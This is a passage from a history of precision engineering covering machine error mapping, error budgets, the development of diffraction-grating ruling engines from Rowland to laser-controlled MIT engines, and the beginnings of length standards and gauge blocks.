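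A builder can also leave the slides as they are, measure their errors and have a computer correct for them. Suppose the measurements along one axis show an error of 4 µm at 100 mm and 6 µm at 150 mm. For a cut at 120 mm, the computer interpolates an error of 4.8 µm and sends the carriage to 119.9952 mm. A measuring machine is easier to correct because the computer only has to subtract 4.8 µm from the reading.

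Rosenfield's *Calibration of a Precision Coordinate Comparator* (1963) set out an error model and correction equations for one kind of measuring instrument. But correction tables were awkward to use on measuring machines and of little use on machine tools until computers could do the arithmetic, according to NIST's *Three Dimensional Metrology*. In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, decided to map the errors of a complete three-axis measuring machine.

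A cheap machine offered the most room for improvement, but most cheap machines had large random errors that no map could correct. The Bureau chose one of the best available, the M5Z from Moore Special Tool, because its horizontal movements repeated to about 25 nanometres. The machine repeated these movements much more precisely than its lead screw could measure them, even though that screw was among the most accurate in the world. The engineers therefore kept the screw to push the carriage and added laser interferometers to measure the carriage's position.

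They then measured the errors at points 5 cm apart throughout the machine's working space. The fine-positioning motors drew current constantly and gave off heat, so the engineers kept them at 20 °C by running temperature-controlled water past them. No measuring machine on the market ran under computer control at the time, so they had to build that system too. They published the results in 1977. By the early 1980s the Bureau had found that most machines move almost as if their parts were rigid. This meant it could measure a table's tilt along one line instead of many, which made mapping far less work.

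According to NIST, error maps made accuracy cheaper. Builders previously had to make an accurate machine repeatable and also keep its errors small, which cost more than meeting one requirement. With a map, the errors could be larger as long as they repeated. NIST attributes much of the rapid improvement in measuring machines during the 1980s to this change, and says that virtually all of them now use error maps.

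The gain is smaller for machine tools, which have to push a cutter through metal. Kurfess gives the example of a grinding machine so stiff that bending it by an inch would take 5 million pounds of force. An ordinary grinding force of 50 pounds still bends it by a quarter of a micrometre. *Rapid Machine Tool Verification for Calibrating CNC Machines* lists cutting forces, heat, the weight of the workpiece, tool wear and backlash (slack in the drive) among the errors that calibration mostly fails to detect or correct. Self-calibration can still deal with much of the geometric error. Zimmermann and Ibaraki calibrated a five-axis machine tool with its own touch probe, and the results agreed with those of a separate test.

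### Designing for errors that repeat

Because a map removes only what repeats, designers try to prevent the errors that don't. One source of trouble is a measuring scale that is not in line with the thing it measures. In 1890 Ernst Abbe, a co-founder of the optical firm Zeiss, advised instrument makers to put the two in a straight line. If they are some distance apart, any tilt of the carriage moves the tool without moving the scale by the same amount, and

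error = distance between scale and tool × angle of tilt (in radians)

Kurfess works this out for a height gauge, a probe on a 10-inch arm that slides up and down a column. A tilt of 10 arc seconds produces an error of about 12 µm at the end of the arm. A micrometer avoids the problem because its screw lies along the line it measures, but a caliper has it because its jaws stick out to one side of its scale. Kurfess warns that fitting an old machine with glass scales of ten times finer resolution can make it less accurate if the only place to attach them is farther from the tool.

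Supports can also cause problems. A solid object can move independently in six ways, along three directions and around three axes, and kinematic design blocks each of these exactly once. An object with too few supports is loose, while extra supports push against each other. Schellekens and colleagues quote the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's warning that an instrument part held in more than six ways becomes strained and distorted, by amounts that only the most exact measurements could specify. Whitworth's three-footed plates avoided this strain.

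Even in a correctly designed support, friction can make the part stick in slightly different positions depending on the direction it came from, an effect called hysteresis. Schellekens and colleagues describe a kinematic support with six contact surfaces that had 0.42 µm of hysteresis. Mounting each surface on an elastic hinge, which let it move slightly sideways instead of rubbing, reduced this to 0.03 µm and made the support only slightly less stiff. An error map could have achieved the same reduction only if the controller kept track of every earlier movement.

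Before building anything, the designer draws up an error budget, which lists every source of error and how much of the total each may use. Kurfess adds up the systematic errors with their signs, since they can cancel, and combines the random ones by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the root. Suppose a machine has systematic errors of +0.4 and −0.1 µm and random errors of 0.4 and 0.3 µm. The total is

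0.3 + √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 µm

Halving the larger random error reduces the total by 0.14 µm, compared with 0.07 µm for the smaller one. A designer can therefore use the budget to decide where to spend money, and also to account for errors that are easy to forget. In *Issues, Concepts, and Standard Techniques in Assessing Accuracy of Coordinate Measuring Machines*, Swyt's budget for measuring a 100 mm block with a laser-based machine includes the effect of the air on the wavelength of the light, the tilt of the carriage, the setting of the probe and the expansion of the block.

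### Rounds of correction

A tool that removes slightly the wrong amount of metal can still produce a very accurate part. If a mechanic has to take off 100 µm and his cut is wrong by a tenth, he is left with an error of 10 µm. He measures again and takes off 10 µm, again wrong by a tenth, and is left with 1 µm. This works until the next correction is too small for him to measure or control.

A simple model captures both parts of the process. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. If e is the error before a round of measuring and correcting, the error afterwards is

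e′ = r × e + f

Here r is the fraction of the old error that remains after a round, and f is the new error each round adds from sources such as friction, drifting temperature and coarse steps. The error stops falling when e′ equals e, at e = f / (1 − r). Errors in the table are in micrometres, starting from 100.

| | r = 0.1, f = 0.1 | r = 0.01, f = 0.1 | r = 0.1, f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
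| After 1 round | 10.1 | 1.1 | 10.01 |
| After 2 rounds | 1.11 | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| After 3 rounds | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| After 4 rounds | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Stalls near | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.011 |

Better methods mostly reduce r, the fraction of the error that remains after each round of correction. An engineer can choose a better reversal, measure at the points that matter, or fit a better equation to the errors. Making r ten times smaller gets the workshop close to its error limit in two rounds instead of four, but barely lowers the limit. Making f, the new error added in each round, ten times smaller lowers the limit tenfold, but this usually requires better bearings, more stable materials or closer temperature control.

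In 2007, Cutting Tool Engineering visited the Japanese machine builder Mitsui Seiki, where workers assembled a machine, measured it, took it apart, scraped the surfaces by hand and put it back together, repeating the process until the machine met its specification. Each scraping pass removed 1 to 3 µm. The whole process took between 80 and 800 hours of labour, depending on the machine, and workers needed five to seven years of training to learn scraping, so avoiding a few rounds could save a lot of skilled labour.

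The company also spent $75,000 a month on temperature control to hold the factory within half a degree of 20 °C and the measuring area within a tenth of a degree. By Slocum's figure for cast iron, a metre-long casting would still expand or contract by up to about 5.5 µm in the factory and 1.1 µm in the measuring area. The costs and times come from the company itself, which sells expensive machines, but they show that a workshop cannot lower f by calculation alone.

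The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it holds f constant. In a real workshop, one round of improvement may produce rounder bearings or a better thermometer, which lower f for the next machines, so the 0.11 µm limit applies only to a particular set of equipment.

### Errors without a known cause

Some engineers would object that f is not a physical limit. John Loxham held that there is nothing random about the behaviour of automatic machine tools. James Bryan, who developed the idea at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, called them "perfectly repeatable just like the stars". Schellekens and colleagues report that Bryan listed seven exceptions, but these concern objects the size of molecules and atoms, and he considered them irrelevant to manufacturing. On this view, a "random" error is one whose cause nobody has found yet, and a skilled enough engineer could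 reduce f without new hardware by finding each cause and correcting for it.

An error can look random because no one has found its cause. A spindle on rollers seems to wander unpredictably until someone notices that its path depends on where the rollers start. Winding the spindle back so that the rollers start in the same place makes the error repeat. Kurfess remarks that engineers often describe an error statistically because they have decided not to pursue it. That can be sensible, since no one needs to understand a machine's errors to a nanometre if it only has to be accurate to 1 µm. But it means that part of any measured f depends on how much effort people have put into finding causes, and better analysis can reduce that part.

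However, knowing what causes an error is not always enough to correct for it. Opening the workshop door lets in cold air, but the controller cannot predict when someone will do this, so it can respond only after parts of the machine have begun to shrink. Kurfess concludes that extra sensors and better control software cannot completely eliminate thermal errors, and that keeping the temperature steady is simpler and cheaper.

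Schellekens and colleagues report that a model of how a milling machine expands and bends removed about 70% of its thermal error. They also report that drift in a different machine fell by a factor of ten after an engineer removed a built-in heat source. The hardware change made the larger improvement, though the model may well have been cheaper than rebuilding the machine.

Correcting for a cause of error also requires a sensor that can track it accurately. When someone calculates the length of a metre of cast iron from its temperature, a thermometer that is wrong by 0.1 °C leaves an error of about 1 µm, even if the equation is perfect.

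## The ruling engine from Rowland to interferometric control

The 1 µm error that the thermometer leaves would ruin a large diffraction grating, in which every groove has to lie within about 25 nanometres of its proper place. Physicists worked on ruling engines for most of a century before they could meet this tolerance over a wide grating. They used both of the methods already described, rubbing parts together until they fitted in every position and measuring the remaining errors so that the machine could correct them.

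### One part in twelve million

George Harrison, dean of science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in *Physics Today* in September 1950 that the spectra of uranium and thorium are so crowded with lines that physicists needed gratings at least 12 inches wide to separate them. With 15,000 grooves to the inch, such a grating has 180,000 grooves, 1.7 µm apart. The engine might cut the last groove a week or two after the first, yet the last groove has to lie within a millionth of an inch (25 nanometres) of its correct position relative to the first. That is an accuracy of one part in 12 million, and Harrison reported that makers had so far managed about one part in seven million.

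The wavelength of light sets the tolerance. Light travels to a groove and back, so moving the groove by 25 nanometres changes the path length by up to 50 nanometres, about a tenth of a wavelength of green light. If the error is much larger, light from that groove arrives out of step with the rest.

Small errors must not add up either. If an engine placed each groove by stepping a set distance from the last, with an independent error each time, the typical error would grow with the square root of the number of steps, as it does with copies of copies. After 180,000 steps it would be 424 times the error of one step. To keep the last groove within 25 nanometres, each step would have to be right to 0.06 nanometres, less than the width of an atom. Inventors often proposed such engines, with magnets that would inch the grating along a wire, but Harrison reports that all of them had worked less well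 than a screw. A screw's thread fixes the nut's position at every point, so an error at one groove does not carry over to later ones.

In return for this trouble, a wide grating gives a high resolving power, which is the wavelength of the light divided by the smallest difference in wavelength that the instrument can separate. The two yellow lines of sodium, at 589.0 and 589.6 nanometres, need a resolving power of about 1,000. For a perfect grating

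resolving power = m × N

where N is the number of grooves and m, the order, is the number of whole wavelengths by which the paths of light from neighbouring grooves differ. With 180,000 grooves, the resolving power is 180,000 in the first order and 900,000 in the fifth.

Michelson (1915), in *The Ruling and Performance of a Ten Inch Diffraction Grating*, gives the same quantity in another form:

resolving power = (W / λ) × (sin i + sin θ)

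Here W is the width of the ruled surface, λ is the wavelength, and i and θ are the angles at which the light arrives and leaves. Neither sine can exceed 1, so the resolving power cannot exceed twice the number of wavelengths that fit across the grating. For a 12-inch grating in green light, the limit is about 1.1 million. Ruling more grooves in the same width does not raise this limit, so makers who wanted more resolving power had to rule wider gratings.

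### Ghosts

An engine that rules 15,000 grooves to the inch using a screw with 20 threads to the inch cuts 750 grooves in each turn of the screw. If the carriage runs slightly ahead in one half of the turn and slightly behind in the other, the error repeats every 750 grooves. This repeating error acts as a second, much coarser grating, which puts a faint false line on either side of every real one. In the first order, the false lines differ from the real one by 1/750 of its wavelength, or 0.7 nanometres for the green line of mercury at 546 nanometres.

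If the greatest displacement of a groove is A and the groove spacing is d, the brightness of a ghost as a fraction of its parent line is approximately

(π × m × A / d)²

as long as the error is small. An error of a millionth of an inch at 15,000 grooves to the inch gives ghosts of 0.2% in the first order and about 6% in the fifth. Because of this, the grating was also the best instrument for testing the engine. A maker could rule a short sample, look at the ghosts around a bright line, and work out an error in the machine that he had no other way of measuring.

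### Rowland's screw

The best gratings of the 1870s were at most about two inches wide. Lewis Rutherfurd, a New York lawyer, ruled them as an amateur. According to Harrison, Henry Rowland, the professor of physics at the Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, heard a speaker there describe how hard it was to space grooves evenly. Rowland remarked that it should not be very difficult, and the speaker challenged him to do it. By May 1882 Rowland had an engine that could rule a surface 6¼ inches long, and had made a grating with nearly 160,000 lines. In *Preliminary notice of the results accomplished*, he claimed that every grating from his machine was good, compared with one in four from Rutherfurd's.

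He started with the screw. Encyclopædia Britannica's *Screw*, an article that he signed with his initials, gives the recipe.

1. The mechanic takes a bar of soft Bessemer steel, which lacks the hard spots of cast steel, and cuts a thread along about 12 inches of it, with roughly 20 threads to the inch. The finished screw will be only 9 inches long.
2. He makes a nut about 11 inches long out of four segments, with collars that draw them together around the screw and wedges that limit the pressure.
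3. He mounts the screw in a lathe and surrounds it with water, whose temperature he keeps constant to 1 °C. Counterweights on pulleys carry the nut, which would otherwise wear down the ends of the screw too far.
4. He puts emery and oil on the thread and runs the nut back and forth along it, turning the nut end for end every ten minutes. He continues for two weeks, tightening the nut as it wears. Over that time he changes to finer emery, slows the lathe to avoid heating, and shortens the travel from nearly 20 inches to about 10.
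5. He finishes with fine silica powder or rouge, cuts off the imperfect ends, and turns the bearings.

The nut grips about 220 threads at once. If the threads are too far apart along one stretch, a rigid nut that fits there will jam where they are closer together. The emery wears away metal where the two parts press hardest, which is where they bind. A long nut can move freely from end to end only if the screw is straight and has the same pitch and diameter throughout, whereas a short nut would follow the screw's errors. Turning the nut around stops a fault at one end of it from wearing a matching fault into the screw, much as the quarter turn exposes a twist in flat plates.

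Rowland's grinding is therefore a generating process only for the evenness of the thread. It cannot correct the pitch itself, because a screw whose threads are all 0.1% too far apart slides just as freely in a nut with the same fault. In a grating, recalibration corrects for that error.

In 1882 Rowland called his screw "practically perfect" because he had found no error as large as a hundred-thousandth of an inch. A large grating required a tolerance ten times smaller. His 6-inch gratings of 1883 had resolving powers above 150,000, five times those of the best prisms, but they also produced many false lines, which spectroscopists still call Rowland ghosts.

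Harrison attributes the ghosts to the screws, but Rowland blamed the mounting, which he considered harder to make than the screw. He wrote that the periodic error in his own machine came entirely from the graduated head that turned the screw, and that it displaced the lines by 1/300,000 of an inch. By the formula above, an error of that size produces ghosts of about 2% in the first order and 9% in the second. Rowland was probably right, because later builders also traced most of their periodic errors to bearings and gears.

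Rowland held that "no workmanship is perfect; the design must make up for its imperfections". He made the nut in two halves, lined with wood, and each half pushed on the carriage by way of a pivoting ring, so the screw did not have to be exactly parallel to the slides. A guide kept the nut from turning, and he cancelled the periodic error by moving this guide back and forth once per revolution of the screw. His engine thus combined a generating process for the thread with a correction for periodic error.

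A 6-inch grating took four days and nights to rule, and Rowland admitted that the result was seldom perfect. He suspected that wear or temperature changes caused the flaws. An iron part 6 inches long grows by 25 nanometres if it warms by 0.015 °C.

### Michelson's corrections

Albert Michelson, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wanted gratings 14 inches wide. According to his daughter, whose account Babcock (1986) repeats in *Diffraction gratings at the Mount Wilson Observatory*, he expected to finish the engine in four or five months. He is said to have regretted "ever having got this bear by the tail", and he and his successors were still working on ruling engines decades later.

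A 14-inch grating needs a screw more than 20 inches long, and Michelson found that the difficulty of making a screw grew much faster than its length. Prolonged grinding also rounds the threads. He therefore stopped grinding once the errors were small and worked on making them constant, so that a mechanism using shaped pieces of metal could correct them. The error maps of the 1970s applied the same principle some sixty years later, using a computer.

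Michelson measured the screw's errors with an interferometer, in which two beams of light overlap and form bright and dark bands, called fringes, that move when one of the mirrors moves. He fixed one mirror to the grating carriage and built a standard out of two other mirrors a fixed distance apart. When the carriage was level with the front of the standard, he saw fringes there. He then turned the screw to move the carriage by the length of the standard, looked for the fringes at the back, and noted how far they were from their expected position. He moved the standard forward and repeated the measurement along the screw. He found periodic errors with a standard 0.1 mm long, and slow changes in pitch with one of 10 mm or more. He could read a tenth of a fringe, which made each measurement accurate to about a millionth of an inch.

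Michelson transferred the periodic correction to the wheel that turned the screw, and the nut now corrected for slow changes. He also floated the carriage on mercury, which reduced its friction to about a tenth. His ten-inch grating had a ruled width of 9.4 inches with 11,700 lines to the inch, so its theoretical resolving power in the sixth order was 9.4 × 11,700 × 6, or 660,000. He reported about 600,000 from a photograph. Other makers later objected to treating this as a record because nobody could test the grating any more, and Harrison conceded that such estimates can easily be very wrong.

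Babcock says the engine never reached the performance Michelson had hoped for. The cams could cancel only the errors present when Michelson measured them, and the periodic errors from the bearing at the end of the screw did not stay constant for long, so the engine's repeatability limited how far careful measurement could improve it.

Michelson had already tried to get around this limit by using light waves instead of a screw to place the grooves. In 1915 he was holding the method "in reserve". It needed a lamp whose light formed clear fringes over the full travel of the carriage, and he did not have one.

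### The two engines at Mount Wilson

By 1912 the astronomer George Ellery Hale had concluded that his Mount Wilson Observatory in California would have to make its own gratings. John Anderson, who had rebuilt one of Rowland's engines, designed a machine that could in principle rule an area of 40 × 60 cm. This "A" engine made excellent gratings by the standards of 1920, but the best measured about 10 × 12 cm. Within ten years the frame had proved too flexible, the diamond carriage had shown serious faults, and the slides were wearing. Babcock judged that the increase in size over earlier engines had been too great.

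Even so, these gratings contributed to important discoveries. In 1928 and 1929 Harold Babcock used one to measure lines of atmospheric oxygen to one part in five million, and found weak bands beside the known ones. He and his colleagues showed that the weak bands came from oxygen-17 and oxygen-18, two previously unknown isotopes (forms of an element that differ in mass). As a result, scientists had to revise the table of atomic weights. Robert Millikan and Ira Bowen used another grating from the A engine, made in 1922, to study atoms in the far ultraviolet, and their work led towards the idea that electrons have spin.

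The observatory's second engine, "B", was deliberately smaller. Its builders made it from better materials between 1929 and 1934, and the toolmaker Elmer Prall cut and lapped a screw that showed no error in later tests of large gratings. The engine still needed years of changes. Elastic strain in the screw and nut made the grating creep forward slightly after each advance, until the builders added a device that disconnected the two. They did not finish rebuilding the rail for the diamond until 1951.

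In 1956 a physicist at the University of Michigan tested a 20 cm wide grating ruled on engine B and measured a resolving power of 676,000, close to the theoretical value of 679,000. The observatory did not fit the engine with an interferometer until 1959, so excellent mechanical work had been enough to bring a grating of this width near its theoretical resolving power.

The 200-inch telescope on Palomar Mountain needed a grating of 30 × 40 cm, which nobody could supply. Bowen proposed a mosaic of four gratings, each 15 × 19 cm, in a holder with fine adjustments. The observatory installed the mosaic in 1950 and used it for 33 years. A mosaic collects as much light as one large grating, but its resolving power is only that of a single piece unless the pieces are aligned to a fraction of a wavelength. Each piece had a resolving power of almost 500,000, which was enough for observing stars.

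To study the Sun, Horace Babcock and his father Harold needed gratings with a resolving power of 600,000 or more. A magnetic field splits spectral lines slightly, and in 1952 they built an instrument that could detect this splitting for fields below one gauss. Within months they had the first convincing evidence that the Sun has a north and a south magnetic pole, with a field of one or two gauss. By 1959 the poles had changed places. Babcock was writing about his own laboratory and discoveries, so his history may overstate their importance, but it describes the instruments and measurements in detail.

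### Waiting for a lamp

An interferometer works best with light of a single wavelength. If a lamp emits two slightly different wavelengths, each forms its own fringes, and the two patterns drift out of step as the mirror moves. With green light and a difference of 0.001 nanometres, the fringes first disappear after the mirror has moved about 7.5 cm.

*Lamps and Wavelengths of Mercury 198* (Meggers and Westfall, 1950) traces how physicists got a purer light. In 1889 Michelson and Edward Morley singled out the green line of mercury as the likely future standard of length. Three years later Michelson found that it was one of the most complex lines he had examined. Physicists took decades to learn why. Using the mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass, they found that natural mercury is a mixture of seven isotopes. Each emits at a slightly different wavelength, and two also have nuclear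 spins that split the line further.

By 1931 the obvious solution was a lamp containing only one mercury isotope with an even mass number, but nobody could separate enough of one from natural mercury. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group turned gold into mercury by bombarding it with neutrons, but in amounts far too small to see or weigh. In 1940 Luis Alvarez suggested using neutrons from a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. This method produced just enough mercury to show that its green line was single.

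Nuclear reactors finally provided enough neutrons. A gold-197 nucleus absorbs a neutron and becomes gold-198, which decays to mercury-198 with a half-life of 2.7 days. Heating the gold drives off the mercury. The US National Bureau of Standards made its first such lamp in 1946, and it ran for about 50 hours. By 1950 reactors had produced enough mercury-198 for several hundred lamps, each needing only a few milligrams. The Bureau and the Atomic Energy Commission announced in March 1951 that laboratories could obtain the lamps, as Physics Today's *Atomic Length Standards* (1951) reported.

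Spectroscopy had thus helped to produce the lamp that would improve its own gratings. Interferometers had resolved the mercury line into several components, so physicists wanted a lamp with a single isotope. Work on ruling engines could not have supplied that isotope. It came from the first large reactors in the United States, which were built to make nuclear weapons.

### Steering by fringes

In the late 1940s the University of Chicago gave Michelson's first engine to MIT, where Harrison's group rebuilt it. The 20-inch screw was originally accurate to within seven millionths of an inch. During the war it had been stored with only its ends supported, and it had sagged by a ten-thousandth of an inch, enough to cause a periodic error forty times too large. *Techniques for Ruling Improved Large Diffraction Gratings*, Harrison's 1971 report to NASA, reports that the assembled engine's positioning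 errors were about 600 times the tolerable amount.

Harrison's remedy was a device he called the commensurator. It compared two electrical signals, one from the fringes, which followed the carriage, and one from a generator that turned with the screw. As long as the screw advanced the carriage evenly, the signals stayed in step. If one got ahead by a fiftieth of a fringe, about 5 nanometres, a motor turned slightly, which both recorded the error on a chart and corrected the carriage.

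The group planned to use the device in stages. First they would measure the screw and cut a cam to remove about 90% of the repeating error. Then, while the engine ruled, the device would correct what remained, including errors that did not repeat, which Michelson's cams could not correct. A machine that measures its own position continuously can correct a disturbance the first time it happens, so repeatability no longer limits its accuracy. Its accuracy then depends on how steady the measurement is and how quickly the machine responds.

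Keeping the measurement steady took a great deal of work. According to MKS, a change in air pressure of 2.5 mm of mercury, which is common from one day to the next, alters the wavelength of light in air by one part in a million. Over 10 inches this shifts the carriage by about 250 nanometres, ten times the tolerance, so the engine also needed a correction for air pressure. In a later engine, the laser that measured the position warmed the machine and created small air currents. Harrison's group had to cool the laser separately to within about a hundredth of a degree of the rest of the machine.

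The screw remained useful because it was steady over short distances and would keep the carriage in place if the fringes vanished briefly. By 1955 the rebuilt engine was producing 10-inch gratings that MIT judged better than any before them, though they scattered more light than the group wanted.

In 1961 Harrison bought a Universal Measuring Machine from the Moore Special Tool company, which also made the machine that the National Bureau of Standards later used for its error map. He aimed to bring the mechanical parts "only to a level readily reached" and rely on optics and electronics for the remaining accuracy. A laboratory could now build a ruling engine from a commercial machine. But the resulting engine, MIT's "B", did not work successfully until sometime between 1966 and 1970. A laser first had to replace the mercury lamp before the engine could travel more than 10 inches under control.

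The Mount Wilson engine stopped the grating for each groove, which kept the grooves straight and left almost half of each cycle for detecting an error. Harrison kept his grating moving continuously because friction and elastic strain vary when a heavy carriage stops and starts. Both engines worked, so the method of control probably mattered less than having a reliable measurement to base it on.

| Engine | When it ruled its best gratings | Widest successful gratings | What placed the grooves |
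|---|---|---|---|
| Rowland's first | From 1882 | About 6 inches | Ground screw with a periodic correction |
| Michelson's first | 1906–1915 (Harrison) | 9.4 inches | Ground screw with corrections from an interferometer |
| Mount Wilson A | 1920–1934 | About 5 inches | Ground screw |
| Mount Wilson B | 1950–1962 | 10 inches | Ground screw, with fringe control from 1959 |
| MIT A | From 1955 | 10 inches | Michelson's old screw, controlled with a mercury lamp |
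| MIT B | 1966–1970 | 16 inches | Moore machine, controlled with a laser |
| MIT C | From 1969 | 15 inches by 1971, later about 24 (MKS) | Larger Moore machine, controlled with a laser |

### Why it took so long

Some of the delay came from missing ideas. In nearly every engine after Rowland's, the screw moved the heavy grating and the diamond crossed it on a separate slide. If the grating's slides were curved, the grating turned slightly as it advanced and the grooves fanned out. Around 1950 John Strong, at Johns Hopkins, used two opposed screws to move the light diamond carriage instead, and slid the grating back and forth along one fixed path, so the grooves stayed parallel even if the slides were curved. Strong seems to have needed little that Rowland had lacked, so this improvement might have come decades earlier. However, Omega Optical, whose predecessor company ran two of these engines,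 found it impractical to adapt them to different groove spacings.

In 1949, Harrison's group developed the echelle, a grating with fewer and coarser grooves. At fixed angles, a grating's resolving power depends on its width, not on its number of grooves. An echelle with 79 grooves to the millimetre therefore matches a grating of the same width with 590 if light strikes both at the same steep angle. At MIT's top speed of 12 strokes a minute, ruling a 12-inch grating with 180,000 grooves takes more than ten days, but ruling a 12-inch echelle with 79 grooves to the millimetre takes about 33 hours. The tolerance on each groove is just as tight, but the temperature has much less time to drift. However, many orders of the echelle's spectrum overlap, and a second instrument has to separate them.

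The wait for a component was different, because physicists knew what they wanted but could not make it. Michelson had tried ruling by light waves before 1915. By 1931 physicists understood what kind of lamp would work, but the first useful one did not appear until 1946. The lamp was probably not the only obstacle, since automatic control also depended on light detectors, amplifiers and fast-acting motors, which improved greatly over the same period. Ruling also required a better surface. Early makers used speculum, a hard alloy of copper and tin that quickly dulled the diamond point, until Strong learned in the early 1930s to deposit soft aluminium films on glass.

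Other steps were inherently slow, though some took less time than their makers thought necessary. Michelson stated in 1912 that lapping his 20-inch screw had taken fifteen years, apparently to emphasise its size. Harrison heard from one of the Chicago group that two later screws for the same engine took about three months of one man's time, spread over a year. Better methods had removed most of the work of making screws, but ruling was harder to speed up. Strong's cam, which moved the carriage evenly while the diamond was cutting and returned it quickly, raised the speed of his small engine to 20 strokes a minute, but a large grating still took days.

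Long runs also gave the engine more time to fail. MIT tried six times to rule a 12-inch grating that needed 135,000 feet of grooves. Each attempt failed for a different reason, so finding one fault did little to prevent the next failure. If an engine has a 10% chance of breaking down on any day, it will complete a ten-day ruling only about one time in three, but a 33-hour echelle more than four times in five.

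Secrecy probably slowed progress too, though it is hard to estimate by how much. Harrison recounts that one German maker never disclosed his process, and that the wife of H. J. Grayson, an Australian nurseryman who had improved ruling techniques, burned his papers within hours of his death. Rowland published little beyond his method for making the screw. Michelson's group never published its large body of testing and design data. Michelson's successor, Henry Gale, turned away a visiting physicist because an earlier visitor had published one of Gale's tricks as his own.

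Printed instructions would not have prevented every mistake. After Rowland's death, a custodian of his engines wanted closer-fitting nuts, so he heated the screws to cast soft metal around them, and the screws buckled. The engines did not work again until 1909, when Anderson had new screws made. People who had worked with such screws knew why Rowland's wooden nuts were better, even though the nuts looked primitive and the custodian's plan sounded sensible.

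Ruling engines needed steady funding, though results might take ten years. Mount Wilson closed its grating laboratory in 1963, just as the B engine reached the precision its builders had long wanted. The observatory was privately funded and could not keep paying for work that seemed peripheral to astronomy, even though the laboratory used only about a third of one scientist's time, half of an optician's, and one full-time assistant. MIT's programme depended on funding from NASA, the US Air Force and the National Science Foundation. Harrison's final report set June 1972 as the programme's end date, with the C engine still unfinished.

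These causes overlapped, so nobody can say how many years each added. Openness and better ideas could have shortened the work on screws and slides considerably. For wide gratings, the wait for a pure light source seems to have been the hardest delay to avoid, because physicists outside the trade first had to discover isotopes, learn to transmute elements and build reactors.

### Gratings without a ruling engine

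Michelson's 1915 paper also contained a proposal for making gratings with no engine at all. Light reflected straight back from a mirror forms a stationary pattern of bright and dark layers, and a photographic plate set at an angle across them would record parallel lines. Makers put a related method into practice in the late 1960s, when they had lasers. They coat a plate with photoresist, a layer whose solubility changes where light strikes it, and expose it to two overlapping laser beams. The spacing of the lines is

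spacing = wavelength / (2 × sin(half the angle between the beams))

so blue-green light of 488 nanometres, in beams 60 degrees apart, gives about 2,050 lines to the millimetre. All the lines form together. There is no screw to cause a periodic error, and the exposure doesn't last for weeks.

According to Gilchrist and Touzet, mechanically ruled gratings of about 1,800 grooves per millimetre were the state of the art until the mid-1960s, and holographic gratings followed within a few years. Omega Optical's predecessor ruled infrared polarisers on one of Strong's engines for 25 years, then switched to holographic polarisers with much finer spacing. Some newer spectrometers use no grating and instead calculate the spectrum from the fringes that form as a mirror moves. In *The diffraction grating*, Harrison (1973) weighed the merits of these instruments against those of gratings, his own speciality.

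Mechanical ruling is still used alongside newer methods. HORIBA's *Diffraction Gratings* lists it with holographic recording and ion etching of holographic masters as current ways to make a master grating, which the company then copies many times. A diamond can give each groove flat, sloping sides that send most of the light into one part of the spectrum, and echelles depend on this.

MKS still operates the second engine that Michelson started, now under laser control, and MIT's B and C engines. *Large Diffraction Grating Ruling Engine With Nanometer Digital Control System* (Loewen, Wiley and Portas, 1987) reported that after the B engine received new controls with steps of 0.09 nanometres, its gratings no longer showed detectable ghosts, which implied a periodic error below 0.5 nanometres. MKS keeps the temperature of the room around its larger engines constant to within 0.005 °C. Before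 each ruling, an operator cuts trial grooves, examines them under an interference or electron microscope, and readjusts the diamond until the grooves have the right shape.

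## Standards of length and materials that keep their size

A physicist can recalibrate a grating whose grooves are all slightly too far apart, but recalibration doesn't help a factory that buys pins from one supplier and bearings from another. If the drawings specify a 20 mm pin in a 20.01 mm hole and the pin maker's ruler is 0.1% too long, his pins will be 20.02 mm wide and will not fit the bearings, although they will fit holes he bores with the same ruler.

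A good local ruler is enough only while all the parts come from one workshop. When they come from several, the measurements need to be traceable, which means that an unbroken chain of comparisons links each one to the definition of its unit, with a stated uncertainty at every step. Calibrating a ruler in this way shows how far it differs from the shared standard, and how uncertain that difference is, but doesn't make the ruler steadier or its divisions finer.

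The uncertainties in the chain are independent, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose a national laboratory knows the length of its standard to 25 nanometres, a calibration company adds 50 nanometres in copying it, and a workshop adds 200. The total is √(25² + 50² + 200²), or about 208 nanometres, and a perfect national standard would reduce it by less than 2 nanometres. These figures are invented, but the workshop commonly adds most of the uncertainty.

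### Whitworth's threads and his measuring machine

In the 1830s each English engineering firm cut screw threads to its own dimensions, so the owner of a machine with a broken bolt often had to go back to the machine's maker. Joseph Whitworth proposed a common system to the Institution of Civil Engineers in 1841. He collected bolts from many workshops and chose thread dimensions close to the average. The sides of his thread met at 55 degrees, and each diameter had one pitch, with 20 threads to the inch on a quarter-inch bolt and 8 on a one-inch bolt.

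A nut and bolt must have the same pitch because the nut grips several threads at once. If the threads of a one-inch bolt are 1% too far apart, they are a quarter of a millimetre out of place after eight turns. The choice of thread angle was more arbitrary. In 1864 the American engineer William Sellers proposed 60 degrees, which works just as well as Whitworth's 55, but bolts from one system don't properly fit nuts from the other.

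Whitworth also built a machine for comparing lengths, and showed it at the Great Exhibition of 1851. It held a bar between two flat faces, one of which moved on a screw with 20 threads to the inch. The screw carried a wheel with 200 teeth, and the worm that drove this wheel had a dial with 250 divisions. One division therefore moved the face by

1/20 × 1/200 × 1/250 = 1/1,000,000 of an inch

or about 25 nanometres. The operator judged contact by touch. He put a small steel plate with parallel sides between the bar and one face, and tightened the screw until the plate no longer fell under its own weight. Whitworth found that mechanics worked far more closely from bars with flat ends than from lines on a rule.

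The machine could resolve a millionth of an inch, but its accuracy must have been coarser. A one-inch steel bar grows by a millionth of an inch when it warms by 0.09 °C, so the operator could easily cause a larger change by touching it. The machine was most useful for finding small differences between two bars, because the screw then moved only a short distance and accumulated little error.

### A hundred blocks for twenty thousand lengths

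Factories that made interchangeable parts needed a separate gauge for almost every dimension. *The Gage Block Handbook* (Doiron and Beers, NIST, 1995) describes making and maintaining these gauges as a significant expense. In 1896 the Swedish machinist C. E. Johansson had the idea of combining blocks from a small set to make many different lengths. Blocks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 mm, for example, can make every whole number of millimetres from 1 to 15.

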